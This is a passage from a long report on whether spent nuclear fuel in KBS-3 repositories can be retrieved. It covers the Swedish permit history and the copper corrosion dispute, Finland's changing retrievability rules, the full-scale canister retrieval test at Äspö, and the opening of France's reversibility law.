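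The application did not discuss retrieval as an alternative, and the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste raised this with the court in 2012. SKB replied that it did not consider reprocessing the fuel in new plants economically defensible or otherwise appropriate. It added that if Sweden invested in advanced reactors, the existing fuel would contain more plutonium than was needed to start them, so some of the fuel would need disposal anyway. This is a reasonable answer to people who want the fuel back as a resource, but it does not address KASAM's oldest reason for retrievability, that the repository might turn out to have a fault.

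The most disputed possible fault was corrosion of the copper canisters. SKB had assumed that once the oxygen in the repository was gone, copper would hardly corrode except through substances such as sulphide in the groundwater. From 2007 onwards, Peter Szakálos and Gunnar Hultqvist of the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm published experiments which they took to show that copper also corrodes in pure, oxygen-free water. They put the rate several orders of magnitude above SKB's estimate and predicted that the canisters could corrode through in a few hundred years, and that hydrogen from the reaction would weaken the metal before then.

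They also pointed to copper coins from the warship *Vasa*, which had corroded badly in the mud outside Stockholm between 1628 and 1961. SKB answered that the mud was full of sulphide, which everyone agrees corrodes copper. In November 2009, the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste held a workshop with both sides and outside experts. The workshop concluded that the results might be correct but that uncertainties remained. The invited experts agreed that published thermodynamic data did not support the proposed reaction. The Council described itself as open-minded but sceptical.

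In January 2018 the court told the government that the repository was permissible only if SKB produced more evidence that the canister would last. It listed several ways the copper might corrode or become brittle, including corrosion in oxygen-free water. It also wanted the law to make clear who would be responsible for the repository in the long term. SSM had reviewed the same canister and recommended approval. SKB submitted further material on the copper in 2019, and on 27 January 2022 the government approved the repository.

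The court did not ask for a way to retrieve the fuel if the copper failed, which fits the principle that a safety case may not rely on retrieval. But if Szakálos and Hultqvist were right, retrieval after closure would be unusually useful as a contingency plan. The canisters would fail within a few centuries, when records of the site might well survive and people might still be able to act on them, whereas most of the failures that a safety analysis considers would happen much later.

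The same corrosion, however, would make retrieval much harder. The Council described retrieval after closure as a traditional mining operation, but assumed the canisters would be intact. A crew that came after the copper had failed might have to handle damaged canisters and contaminated clay. To benefit from retrieval, people would have to act on laboratory evidence, before anything had visibly gone wrong underground.

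So the copper dispute is a better argument for continuing the research than for changing the tunnels. Section 4 of SSMFS 2008:21 requires SKB to tell SSM without unnecessary delay if it finds or suspects that a barrier will perform worse than predicted in the safety analysis. SSM also advises SKB to keep up with new knowledge that bears on safety until the repository closes.

### The permits and what they leave out

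After the government's approval, the case went back to the court and to SSM to set detailed conditions. The court granted the environmental permit in October 2024. The permit covers fuel from the 12 reactors of the existing Swedish programme, six of which are still running, and World Nuclear News' *Sweden breaks ground for used fuel repository* notes that it does not cover waste from any new reactors. SKB's proposed conditions had addressed bird nesting periods, protected species and nitrogen in the process water, among other matters. The main condition under the Nuclear Activities Act is SSM's stepwise review.

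None of the conditions SKB describes covers retrieval or monitoring of the barriers after closure. Section 8 still governs both, and it leaves it to SKB to propose either. In 2010 the Council took the view that nobody should need to measure how the barriers perform after closure, although safeguards would continue. SSM does advise drawing up a strategy before closure for preserving information about where the repository is, what it contains and how SKB built it. The stated purpose is to keep people from drilling into it by accident, but anyone who wanted to retrieve the fuel would need the same information.

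Parliament has not filled the gap either. In 2000, members of the Left Party and the Greens argued that Sweden was trying to meet conflicting requirements, because the fuel was supposed to be both retrievable and so inaccessible that nobody needed to guard it. The Left Party argued in its motion that KBS-3 could compete with deep boreholes only if retrieval took priority, and both parties wanted an open discussion of the priorities before SKB settled on a method. The responsible committee recommended no action, and parliament rejected the motions. Parliament also rejected a later Green motion asking the government to commission its own study of boreholes, on the ground that this was SKB's job alone.

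Parliament did not legislate on retrievability, although many members supported it. When the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste surveyed members in 2013, slightly more than half of the 200 who answered wanted a design that allowed retrieval. Surveys of the public in 2008 had found more support for an accessible repository than for a permanent one, though a third of people had no opinion and support for retrievability fell after 2010. Perhaps members saw little need to legislate for something that KBS-3 already allowed. As a result, SKB made a choice that its critics thought belonged to parliament, and later governments mostly reviewed that choice.

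MKG, the Swedish environmental movement's office for reviewing nuclear waste, opposed the application largely because of the copper. It appealed after the court granted the permit, and Energy Monitor reported that the appeal might delay the project. A promise that later generations could retrieve the canisters is unlikely to win over critics who expect them to fail within centuries. These critics will want a different canister or a different method.

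SKB has started work above ground but may not excavate the rock until SSM has approved its safety analysis. SSM was still reviewing the analysis in August 2025. SKB has announced that it has hired the construction company Implenia to build the access routes down to 500 metres and the first parts of the repository.

In March 2026 Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten's *Fud-program 2025* (2026) recommended that the government find that the latest edition of the research programme meets the reactor owners' obligations. The government approved the programme's continuation on 18 June, according to Regeringskansliet's *Regeringen godkänner fortsatt program för slutförvar* (2026). Vattenfall, the state-owned power company, expects the first canisters to be placed in the repository at the end of the 2030s, according to its article *One of the world's first final repositories for spent nuclear fuel*. Until then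 SKB can change how it prepares for retrieval without having to move any canisters.

### Who is responsible after closure

The court's other question, about long-term responsibility, was answered in 2020. Before then, the Nuclear Activities Act held the reactor owners responsible until SSM found that they had met their obligations, which it could do once it had approved the closure. It was less clear who would be responsible after that. The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste pointed out in 2010 that a reactor owner could then dissolve itself, while SKB might remain liable for environmental damage under a different law. The state had accepted ultimate responsibility under the Joint Convention, but this meant only that it would step in if nobody else could or would act.

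The 2020 amendments clarified that the state takes over responsibility for the repository once it is permanently sealed, as SKB explains. Söderberg had assumed this when he worked out who would pay for a late retrieval.

The same amendments require a special government permit for closure. A government, probably in the 2080s or later, will therefore decide whether to seal the repository, and it could refuse. That gives a later generation a formal say, much as Thunberg wanted. But SSM's rules do not count backfilling during operation as closure, so most of the canisters will have been behind clay for years by the time the government considers the permit. If it refused, the shafts would stay open and the pumps would keep running, but reaching those canisters would still require digging out their tunnels.

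Ownership is separate from responsibility. The Council warned in 2010 that the fuel might be worth a lot of money one day, and that the state could not assume it would own it. The parent companies of former reactor owners might claim it, and so might whoever owned the land by then. Disputes could arise even before closure, if one reactor owner had finished depositing its fuel and another wanted to take some back out. After closure, retrieving the fuel would require new licences under both the Nuclear Activities Act and the Environmental Code. A government acting because the repository was unsafe could at least cite its responsibility for the site, but a government that wanted to sell the fuel might first have to prove that it owned it.

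## Finland's retrievability requirement of 1999 and its removal in 2008

Sweden has always left it to SKB to decide whether disposed fuel will be retrievable. Finland, which planned to use the same canisters and clay, added a retrievability requirement to its safety rules in 1999 and removed it in 2008. A separate requirement that Posiva plan how to open the repository and estimate the cost stayed in force after that, until the company applied for its construction licence.

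### The decision of 1999

The Finnish Government issued Decision 478/1999, on the safety of spent fuel disposal, on 25 March 1999, and it took effect on 1 May. Section 7 required disposal to be planned so that long-term safety would not depend on surveillance of the site, and so that people could open the repository if advancing technology made this expedient (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 1999).

The decision gives only technical progress as a reason for opening the repository, which is narrower than the reasons discussed in Sweden. It does not mention a faulty barrier or a later generation's right to choose, although a repository that people can open for one reason can also be opened for another. Section 10 of the same decision required a depth at which human intrusion would be very difficult. This is compatible with retrievability because a state can bring mining equipment and take its time,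 which an intruder usually cannot.

The decision does not explain why the Government required retrievability. The Ministry of Trade and Industry presented it for adoption towards the end of the environmental impact assessment, which ran from 1997 to 1999, and Posiva applied for approval of its project on 26 May 1999, two months after the decision. Eurajoki, the municipality that includes Olkiluoto, could veto the project, and the dates alone do not show whether the requirement was meant to win its consent. Its council voted only in January 2000, when the requirement had been in force for eight months, but the council or local residents could have asked for it earlier.

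STUK then had to interpret the half-sentence requirement in a way it could check. In its appraisal, published as *Posiva's application for a Decision in Principle concerning a disposal facility* (Ruokola, ed., 2000), STUK took the requirement to mean that people must be able to retrieve the canisters even after closure, in practice for as long as the engineered barriers still contained the radioactive substances. Retrieval had to be technically feasible "with reasonable resources", and measures to make it easier were not to impair long-term safety.

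On this reading the requirement would apply for at least several thousand years, the period for which section 8 of the decision expected the barriers to hold. No regulator could enforce a duty for that long, so the requirement makes sense only as a design rule that obliges the builders to leave a repository a later society could open if it had the means.

KBS-3 already met the retrievability requirement, although STUK noted that retrievability had not originally been a basis for the design. A 1999 report for Posiva by Saanio and Raiko had found that crews could retrieve canisters during operation and after closure with reasonable effort, using much the same technology as for building and running the repository. STUK mentioned one possible change to Posiva's plans, which was to keep some of the main tunnels and shafts open after the last canister was in place, if people wanted this when the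 time came. This would allow monitoring and make retrieval easier. The tunnels holding the canisters would still have to be backfilled without unnecessary delay. STUK saw no way to monitor the canisters directly in wet crystalline rock without impairing safety.

STUK supported the project and considered the fuel retrievable, but it did not expect the option to be used much. It thought it highly unlikely that the fuel would ever be retrieved for safety reasons. The most likely reason was that a worldwide growth of nuclear power would make the fuel attractive as a raw material, and retrieval would then depend on whether it was profitable. STUK did not rule out the technical advance mentioned in the decision, but it pointed out that two decades of international research had produced no revolutionary innovation, and that no foreseeable one would remove the need for a deep repository.

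### The plans required by the decision-in-principle

A large nuclear facility in Finland needs a decision-in-principle before it gets a construction licence. The Government has to find that the project serves the overall good of society, and Parliament has to ratify the decision. Eurajoki's approval became legally final in November 2000, the Government made its decision on 21 December, and Parliament ratified it in May 2001. The vote was 159 to 3, with one abstention and 37 members absent, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Finland approves world's first waste site*.

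In its application, Posiva appealed to both duties that Thunberg had described in Sweden. It said the repository would free later generations from looking after the fuel and would also let them bring it back to the surface. It added that there would be decades to improve the method or change the plans.

The Government's own reasons mostly concerned the first duty. In *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2000), the Finnish Government argued that waste from the present generation's electricity should not become a burden on later ones. It also wanted the programme to continue without a break so that Finland would keep its expertise. STUK had warned that a long pause would make it hard to keep or regain the necessary experts, especially if Finland built no more reactors. The decision ends with a long list of reasons for finding the project in society's interest,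 and retrievability is not among them.

The retrievability requirement appears instead as an obligation on Posiva. Before it could receive a construction licence, the company had to submit sufficiently detailed plans for reopening the repository, covering the technology, the safety of the work and anything else that would affect it, and an up-to-date cost estimate. The plans also had to meet the condition that neither reopening nor retrievability may impair long-term safety.

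KBS-3 satisfied the 1999 rule without any extra work, but the obligation in the decision-in-principle gave a particular company a task and a deadline, and gave STUK a retrieval plan to review. A Finnish government could have refused a licence if the company had not produced the plan, whereas Sweden's National Council for Nuclear Waste could only complain that SKB had none.

The Government asked for an estimate of the cost but did not ask anyone to set the money aside. Posiva's owners pay into a state fund for the future costs of managing their waste. But once the authorities approve closure, the state becomes responsible for the repository and any intervention it may need. STUK's *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* (2005), Finland's national report under that treaty, calls such intervention unlikely. The estimate would thus give a future government a rough idea of what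 it might have to pay, much as Söderberg's scenarios did for Sweden.

The decision also left the ministry free to order the power companies to follow the development of other methods and report whether these affected the case for the repository. Such an order deals with technical progress more directly than the 1999 rule did, because being able to open a repository is of little use if nobody is looking for a better method. Monitoring also costs little and can start long before any fuel is buried.

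### What the 2008 decree changed

On 27 November 2008, the Finnish Government issued the *Government Decree (736/2008) on the safety of disposal of nuclear waste*, which brought together the safety rules for all nuclear waste disposed of in bedrock. The decree took effect on 1 December and repealed Decision 478/1999, along with a 1991 decision on waste from running the reactors.

Much of the old section 7 has a counterpart in the decree. Posiva still had to take account of how the fuel's radioactivity falls during interim storage, use high-quality technology and avoid unnecessary delay. The decree does not include the requirement that people be able to open the repository. The sentence that contained this requirement also ruled out relying on surveillance of the site for long-term safety, and by 2010 that rule was in section 7h of the Nuclear Energy Act itself.

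The decree gives no reason for the omission. Within eighteen months the Government asked for the plans again, so the omission does not show that it had turned against retrieval. In May 2010 it approved an enlargement of the repository for fuel from a planned reactor, Olkiluoto 4. That decision, the Finnish Government's *Valtioneuvoston periaatepäätös 6. päivänä toukokuuta 2010 Posiva Oy:n hakemukseen käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitoksen* (2010), required Posiva's application for a construction licence to include plans for opening the repository, covering the technology, the safety of the work and the cost.

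From December 2008 Finland had no general rule requiring retrievability, but a condition still required this company to show how retrieval would work. This may be why descriptions of Finnish policy differ. The NEA's survey, which records Finland as having a requirement, went out in 2008, and the old rule was in force until December of that year.

The ministry's review of spent fuel management, attached to the 2010 decision, gives three possible reasons for wanting the fuel back. There might be a breakthrough in transmutation, which uses nuclear reactions to turn long-lived radioactive substances into less dangerous ones. Someone might find a defect in the barriers during or after disposal. Or new technology might make the fuel useful for producing energy.

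However, the review points out that disposal is supposed to leave later generations with no duty of care. Taken to its conclusion, this means they need not even know the repository exists. To retrieve the fuel, people would have to know where it is and how it was packed, and the ministry thought that preserving this knowledge would also make deliberate or criminal intrusion more likely.

This worry about records is reasonable, but it is a weak argument against retrievability because Finland had decided to keep the records anyway. The 2008 decree required a record of every waste package, including its contents and position underground, and made STUK responsible for permanently storing information about the repository. International safeguards also require the authorities to know where the fuel is. Anyone able to misuse this information could do so whether or not the law required the fuel to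 be retrievable.

STUK described retrieval more cautiously in 2010 than it had ten years earlier. In its new appraisal, also attached to the decision, it wrote that disposal was meant to be permanent, and that people could return the fuel to the surface at any stage while the canisters were still tight, but that this would take considerable technical and financial resources. In 2000, STUK had asked for retrieval to be feasible with reasonable resources. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a state with a good enough reason might consider a very large cost reasonable. But only the earlier wording set a limit, however vague, on how expensive Posiva could make retrieval.

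### STUK's review of Posiva's plans in 2015

Posiva applied for its construction licence in December 2012 and included a report on opening the repository and an estimate of the cost. STUK (2015) reviewed the application for the ministry. Since the 2008 decree had no requirement on opening, STUK assessed the report and estimate against the decision-in-principle. It restated that the purpose of disposal is to isolate the fuel from living things, not to make the repository easy to open.

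STUK nevertheless found that crews could open the repository and retrieve the canisters safely with current working methods, mainly because the canisters should stay sealed long enough to be lifted out without risk of contamination. The rock would also withstand the opening of the tunnels. Posiva and SKB had jointly tested a way of removing the clay with salt water, and STUK accepted that the method had been sufficiently demonstrated. Posiva had also considered the conditions a later crew would face, such as rock warmed by the fuel and the need for radiation protection. STUK concluded that the option of retrieval did not endanger safety after closure.

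Posiva could offer retrieval without endangering safety largely because KBS-3 needed no special measures for it, as Finland had told the NEA. STUK's finding is good evidence that Finland did not have to trade safety for this degree of retrievability, but much weaker evidence that the same holds for a repository with extra features to make access easier, such as tunnels that stay open for a century after the last canister is in place.

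The finding also depends on the canisters being leaktight. That is probably a safe assumption if people want the fuel for a new kind of reactor, but not if they want it back because the copper is corroding, as in the Swedish dispute.

One part of the design deliberately makes retrieval slightly harder. When Posiva closes the repository, it will fill the spaces near the surface with structures that hinder entry. A crew licensed to retrieve the fuel would have to dig through these or go around them. This is probably a small obstacle compared with reaching fuel more than 400 metres down, and it protects against entry by people who do not know what is below them.

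In its discussion of retrieval, STUK confirms that Posiva supplied a cost estimate but does not repeat the figure. The figure would help show whether retrieval is a realistic option or only a theoretical one. Fuel could be called "technically retrievable" whether a government would approve the cost for a modest benefit or consider it only in an emergency.

The review also covers a design variant in which retrieval might have mattered more. Posiva had asked for permission to place canisters horizontally in holes up to 300 metres long, instead of one by one in vertical holes. Each canister and its clay would go into a perforated cylinder. STUK saw possible advantages in quality control, cost and the amount of rock to excavate, and possible problems with leaking water, earthquakes and the drilling. It found no reason why the variant could not meet the safety requirements, though Posiva had not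 yet submitted a full safety case for it.

This comparison does not cover retrieval. To reach the innermost canister in a 300-metre hole, a crew would presumably have to remove the others first. In the vertical design, it could open one tunnel and go to one hole. Under the 1999 decision, STUK would have had to consider whether retrieval from the longer hole was still feasible with reasonable resources. Under the 2008 decree, it could approve the change of design on safety grounds alone, although the plans for reopening would presumably have had to cover the new design. The old rule added nothing to the vertical design, but it could have made a difference if Posiva had moved to another design.

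### The repository in 2026

The project has kept fairly close to the timetable the Government set in 1983, when it told the power companies to choose a site by the end of 2000, to have the plans for a construction licence ready by the end of 2010 and to prepare for disposal from about 2020. The site was chosen on time. The ministry later allowed two more years for the construction licence application, and Posiva met the new date.

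The operating licence took longer. STUK first had to confirm that the facility met the safety requirements of the Nuclear Energy Act. Nuclear Engineering International's *Posiva repository clears safety review* described this confirmation as clearing the main technical barrier to a licence. Posiva still needs STUK's final inspection before it may bring in any fuel, so Finland could still reverse its decision by leaving the fuel in the storage pools.

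Retrieval will remain comparatively easy for a long time after disposal begins, because the shafts and the central tunnel will stay open for as long as Posiva is placing canisters. A crew would only have to reopen the right deposition tunnel and remove the clay. In its 1999 application, Posiva expected to close the repository between 2040 and 2100, depending on how long Finland went on producing nuclear power. It now expects to be working there into the 2120s, so the first canisters may be within reach of open tunnels for about a century. The period of easiest retrieval has therefore become longer since Finland dropped its retrievability requirement, though for unrelated reasons.

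The plan for opening the repository may not last as well. The decision-in-principle required the plan before the construction licence but set no date for revising it. The 2008 decree required Posiva to update its safety case every 15 years, unless the licence said otherwise, and again before closure, but it had no similar rule for the opening plan. Unless someone revises it, a government deciding in the 2120s whether to close the repository would have a retrieval plan and a cost estimate from 2012. The estimate would be long out of date, and the plan would describe the tunnels as Posiva intended to build them rather than as built.

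If a new Finnish requirement is justified, it is probably one to keep this plan up to date. Posiva could revise the plan along with the safety case, at little expense and without disturbing the clay or the rock. The state would benefit most, since it would have to organise any retrieval after closure. The requirement could be added to a licence condition or to the Nuclear Energy Act, which the Government proposed to rewrite completely in *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till kärnenergilag* (2025).

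## How a KBS-3 canister would be retrieved, and what easier access would cost

SKB freed a full-size canister at Äspö, its underground laboratory near Oskarshamn, by using salt water to remove the clay, a method STUK accepted in 2015. How hard a retrieval would be depends mainly on whether the clay has swollen and how much of the repository the builders have filled in.

### Before and after the clay swells

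When a canister goes into its hole, the buffer is a stack of hard, fairly dry clay blocks. Ten rings surround the canister, with solid blocks below and above it. Each solid block weighs about 2.1 tonnes, so a crew needs a crane to remove those on top. At this point, only the canister's own weight holds it in place. Nirvin (2007), in *Retrieval of deposited canister for spent nuclear fuel*, explains that the machine that lowered the canister can lift it out. The machine has shielding to protect the crew from the radiation that passes through the canister wall.

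Groundwater then seeps into the hole, and the clay swells and grips the canister. Kalbantner and Sjöblom (2000), in *Techniques for freeing deposited canisters*, calculated that pulling a 25-tonne canister out of swollen clay might take a force of 800 to 1,500 tonnes. A rough check gives a similar result. The clay presses on about 16 square metres of canister wall at around 5 megapascals, or 50 times atmospheric pressure, for a total force of about 8,000 tonnes. If friction is between a tenth and a fifth of that, the pull must be about 800 to 1,600 tonnes. Such a pull would bring the canister wall close to the stress at which it deforms permanently, so the crew has to remove the clay first.

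Kalbantner and Sjöblom compared twelve ways of doing this, including drilling, high-pressure water jets, cooling and electric current. Drills could damage the canister, and direct current produced an explosive mixture of hydrogen and oxygen. They also found no way to locate the canister precisely before opening the hole, which counted against any tool that had to cut close to the copper. Only flushing with low-pressure salt water seemed clearly worth developing.

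In this method, three mixers and three pumps stir a 4 per cent solution of calcium chloride over the top of the clay. The salt breaks up the clay chemically, and the moving liquid carries the loose material away and exposes fresh clay. The pumps lift the slurry out of the hole, and a centrifuge removes most of the clay so the crew can reuse the liquid. Without the centrifuge, each canister would leave about 300 cubic metres of slurry. The liquid also shields the crew from radiation as long as it covers enough of the canister. Kalbantner and Sjöblom thought the process would be easy to run remotely.

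### The test at Äspö

SKB published several reports on its full-scale trial under the title *Canister Retrieval Test*. In the report on installation, Thorsager, Börgesson and colleagues (2002) wrote that the trial was meant to show that SKB could retrieve the waste if a better disposal solution appeared. Eng (2008) described the retrieval, and Kristensson and Börgesson (2015) wrote the final report.

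The test took place 420 metres underground, in a hole 8.75 metres deep and about 1.75 metres wide. SKB put electric heaters in a copper canister to imitate the heat of spent fuel, aiming for about 90 degrees Celsius at the canister's surface. Strips of filter material on the rock wall supplied groundwater to wet the clay faster. The tunnel above was not backfilled, so a concrete plug and a steel lid, anchored to the rock by nine sets of steel cables, held the clay down.

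The heating and wetting began in October 2000 and lasted five years. SKB then switched off the heaters and waited three months for the clay to cool from about 50 to 26 degrees. Workers took samples and dug out the upper half of the clay by hand. Two people needed at least a day to remove one block, even after core drilling had cut it into quarters. Only about 30 centimetres separated the canister from the rock, and Eng concluded that digging by hand below the middle of the canister would be very difficult.

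In May 2006, the crew used salt water on the lower half. The method worked, but wires and bits of filter mat from the experiment clogged the pumps, and a steel tube from an instrument jammed one of the mixers. A real deposition hole would contain none of these. On its best day the equipment removed 656 kilograms of clay in about seven hours. At that rate, freeing a canister from 16.5 tonnes of clay would take just under 180 hours, or about a week of continuous work. This estimate is based on that one day, although earlier full-scale trials had suggested a similar 200 to 220 hours.

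The deposition machine then lifted the canister out easily, although up to a metre of clay remained around parts of its base. The clay above the canister was still partly dry, so SKB had not quite reached the full saturation it wanted. This only slightly weakens the result, because the clay was saturated where the crew used the salt water.

Kristensson and Börgesson note that the test did not include digging out a backfilled tunnel, handling radiation shielding, or dealing with clay and washing water that might be radioactive. SKB had also planned to compare techniques in two holes, but it used the second hole for another experiment. A real crew could not switch off the heat from spent fuel and wait for it to cool, or dig by hand beside an unshielded canister. The test is therefore good evidence that salt water can free an intact canister from swollen clay, but much weaker evidence of how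 a crew would do the work around real fuel.

### After backfilling and closure

Once the tunnel is full, a crew has to break through the plug at its end and dig out the backfill before it can start on the buffer. SKB and Posiva have done this too, in another experiment at Äspö called the Prototype Repository. Starting in 2010, they opened a 23-metre section that had been heated and naturally wetted for about seven years. *Prototype Repository* (Johannesson and Hagman, 2013) describes the method. Together the two experiments cover most of the physical steps, but neither used radioactive fuel.

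The crew should not receive much more radiation from the canisters than the workers who filled the tunnel did, because the clay above each canister is still in place. Heat is probably more of a nuisance. When SKB started a second heated experiment six metres from the test canister, the clay around the canister became warmer. A long row of canisters would warm the rock along the whole tunnel, and the crew would have to restore ventilation and drainage as it advanced.

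The distance to the canister also affects how hard it is to retrieve. SKB rejected a design that would have placed canisters in a few tunnels several kilometres long. SKB considered it much harder to retrieve a damaged canister from these than from the shorter tunnels of KBS-3.

After closure, the crew would first have to dig down again, through the filled shafts or new ones. It would need pumps, power, ventilation and hoists, as in any deep mine, along with shielded equipment. According to the NEA, a regulator might also require research and a demonstration before approving techniques that did more than reverse the original steps. After several centuries, the fuel would be cooler and emit less radiation, but the crew would still need shielding.

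The number of canisters may matter as much as the depth. At 180 hours each, one set of equipment working day and night would need over 120 years to free the 6,000 canisters planned for Forsmark. Ten sets could do it in about 12 years, not counting the digging, lifting and transport. The 400 canisters of SKB's old first stage would have taken one set about eight years. The word "retrievable" therefore applies both to a damaged canister that takes a week to free and to a full set of canisters whose retrieval would be an industrial project as large as the original disposal.

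All of this assumes that the canister is still sealed, so retrieval is much easier with a long-lasting canister. If it has leaked, the salt water will pick up radioactive material, and the centrifuge, tanks and discarded clay may become radioactive waste. The crew might also be unable to lift a badly corroded canister in one piece.

### What keeping the tunnels open would cost

An operator could make retrieval easier by delaying backfilling or closure. The NEA mentions several reasons for keeping a repository open longer, such as letting heat escape, checking that the waste is in place as planned and giving the public time to gain confidence. The effect on safety depends a good deal on which tunnels stay open.

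The tunnel directly above the canisters is the most sensitive, because its backfill holds the clay buffer down. Within seven weeks of the start of the test at Äspö, the cables holding the lid were carrying a load of about 150 tonnes. The lid still rose by about 36 millimetres over the five years, and the clay beneath it became less dense. Without a lid or backfill, the clay would swell into the tunnel and lose some of the density that makes it a good seal. To leave a deposition tunnel empty for decades, an operator would therefore have to install and maintain a strong temporary lid on each hole.

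Leaving only the main tunnels and shafts open is less harmful, since the buffer and backfill around the canisters can stay as designed. But it keeps air in the repository, and the oxygen in air corrodes copper. In a sealed repository, the oxygen soon runs out. The clay in the Äspö hole had about 2,270 litres of empty pore space at the start. If air filled all of that space and all its oxygen turned copper into copper(I) oxide, about 5 kilograms of copper would corrode. Spread evenly over the canister, that is about 0.03 millimetres of the 50-millimetre shell. Air trapped in the backfill would add to this, and corrosion can be deeper in some spots than others, but the amount of trapped oxygen limits the total.

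An open tunnel has no such limit, because ventilation keeps bringing in fresh air. Oxygen should move slowly through the backfill and the buffer, so keeping the main tunnels open for a few more decades would probably cause little corrosion of canisters already behind backfill. A canister beneath an open deposition tunnel has less protection.

Open tunnels also need drainage. Pumping draws groundwater towards the repository and can leave some deposition holes short of water, so their clay takes longer to swell. At Äspö, the clay just above the canister dried out during the first year and was still not saturated after five, despite the artificial watering. Dry clay also conducts heat less well, so the canister stays hotter. Long pumping may also draw up saltier water from below, and salt makes the clay swell less. These effects vary from hole to hole, so an average for the whole repository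 could hide a few badly affected holes.

The rock seems a smaller worry at these sites. A study of rock cores from the Äspö hole found that excavation and heating had probably caused slight micro-fracturing near the wall, but its strength tests showed no damage. Calculations for the same rock had predicted stresses high enough to start cracks. The NEA notes that rock can slowly deform and equipment can age while a repository is open, and that the safe length of a delay depends on the type of rock. Even in hard crystalline rock, open tunnels need continued inspection and repair.

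The most serious danger is that people abandon the repository before closing it. The pumps would stop, the tunnels would flood, and the open shafts would give water and people an easier route to the fuel. Nobody can estimate the chance well, but it clearly grows the longer the repository stays open. If it were 0.1 per cent a year, it would be about 10 per cent over one century and 26 per cent over three. At 0.5 per cent a year, it would be about 39 per cent over one century and 78 per cent over three. Onkalo will be open for about a century anyway. Keeping it open for a second century would nearly double the risk at the lower rate, and for most of the fuel the only benefit would be easier access.

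Some ways of making retrieval easier avoid these drawbacks. Kalbantner and Sjöblom thought that SKB should have the equipment, procedures and skills for retrieval in the same way as for disposal. An operator can keep a working nozzle and a trained crew for as long as it is placing canisters, without leaving any tunnel open for retrieval. Neither these preparations nor a tunnel abandoned in 2200 would help a society that wanted the fuel in 2300.

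### How anyone would notice a fault

Retrieval can help only if somebody notices that a canister is faulty, and SKB expects the canisters to far outlast any instrument. In the Äspö test, SKB put 122 sensors in the clay and counted how many still worked after five years, which gives some idea of how well instruments survive.

| Type of sensor in the clay | Installed | Working at the end |
|---|---|---|
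| Temperature | 32 | 32 |
| Humidity, type for drier clay | 25 | 7 |
| Humidity, type for nearly saturated clay | 26 | 24 |
| Water pressure | 13 | 10 |
| Total pressure | 26 | 21 |

Most of the failed humidity sensors stopped giving useful readings when the clay became as wet as SKB intended, so this result is better than it may look. Inside the canister, every temperature sensor failed within three years. The heaters also failed repeatedly, because water got into their power cables under a lid meant to protect the connections. Newer instruments may do better, but they would have to last thousands of times longer to cover the canister's intended lifetime.

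Working sensors can also give misleading readings. The pressure sensors beside the canister showed about 3 to 5 megapascals, whereas samples of the same clay gave 6.3 to 9.3 in the laboratory, probably because the sensors had made the clay around them less dense. The researchers had over a hundred instruments around the canister, but they still had to dig it up to learn how wet the clay was. The clay they removed showed that water had filled about 93 per cent of the available pore space, whereas the water SKB had recorded adding would have filled only 71 per cent.

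These instruments might all miss a small hole in a canister. KASAM explained that radioactive substances from a leak would move very slowly and that most would stick to the clay or rock on the way. This is how the barriers protect people, but it also delays any warning. By the time someone detected radioactivity in a borehole outside the repository, the leak might be very old, and it could be hard to tell which canister it came from.

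After closure, people can still take measurements from the surface and in deep boreholes, which the NEA thinks could show how the repository as a whole is changing. The NEA says instruments should not weaken the barriers, which rules out running a cable through the clay to every canister. In the NEA's view, a society that has agreed to close a repository should no longer need measurements from inside it to be sure it is safe.

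However, some faults that retrieval could fix would occur early. A weld may be defective, a machine may scrape the copper, or a crew may place the clay badly or choose a hole with too much water. People could discover these mistakes while the repository is operating, often without sensors underground. Suppose that in 2045 an inspector at Olkiluoto finds that the equipment for checking welds had been out of adjustment for a month. Posiva plans to dispose of at most 60 canisters a year, so it could use its records to identify the roughly five canisters affected. Washing away the clay around them with one set of equipment would take five or six weeks, plus the time needed to open the tunnel.

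For such faults, good records and inspections matter more than long-lived sensors. Kalbantner and Sjöblom thought the operator should use its quality control to decide when, and on what evidence, it accepts a canister as finally disposed of. That decision is best made before the clay swells, or at least before the crew fills the tunnel. STUK applied similar reasoning to the rock. It required Posiva to prove, while building the first deposition tunnels, that its method of choosing suitable rock was reliable. An error found at that stage would affect a few holes instead of thousands.

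Early checks would not catch a slow fault that affects every canister, such as copper corroding faster than SKB expects. Laboratory research could reveal it, and so could opening a finished part of the repository, as SKB and Posiva did at Äspö. An operator could retrieve one of the first canisters after 20 or 30 years and examine the copper and clay while the shafts were still open for other work. This would also be the first test of retrieval with real fuel, but it would expose workers to some radiation and show only the first few decades of a very long process.

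## France's law of reversible disposal

Under French law, the government may authorise a deep repository only if, for at least 100 years, later generations will be able to change the plan and take waste back out. Sweden leaves retrievability to SKB, and Finland dropped it from its rules in 2008. The French rule applies to Cigéo, a repository that Andra, the national radioactive waste agency, wants to build about 500 metres down in a layer of clay near Bure, a village in eastern France.

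### How reversibility became law

French officials looked for a disposal site in the 1980s, but protests in the candidate areas led the prime minister, Michel Rocard, to suspend the search in 1990. OPECST, an office in which members of both chambers of Parliament assess scientific questions, then studied what to do instead. Its work supplied nearly the whole text of an act of 30 December 1991, according to the office's evaluation of the Cigéo project, *L'évaluation de la demande d'autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo* (Amblard and Salmon, 2026).

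The act ordered research on transmutation, long-term storage and deep disposal, and allowed disposal to be either reversible or irreversible. In 1997 the authorities held public inquiries in three areas where Andra wanted to build an underground laboratory, two in clay and one in granite. Residents and local politicians asked for reversibility, and when the government chose Bure in 1998, it told Andra to work on that basis.

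A 2006 act made deep disposal the method for waste too dangerous to keep at or near the surface, and required that disposal stay reversible for at least 100 years. The act did not define reversibility, and Parliament had to set its conditions in another act before the government could authorise a repository.

That act, dated 25 July 2016, defined reversibility, but it also allowed the government to authorise Cigéo by decree, with Parliament voting only after a pilot phase. Members therefore lost the vote they would have held with Andra's application in front of them.

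### What the definition covers

Article L. 542-10-1 of France's Environmental Code defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating a repository section by section, or to re-evaluate earlier choices and change how the waste is managed. Under the article, the means are staged construction, adaptable design and flexible operation, and reversibility includes the possibility of retrieving packages already in place. ASNR's *Avis n° 2025-AV-016 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection* (2025), the safety authority's opinion on Cigéo, quotes the definition in full.

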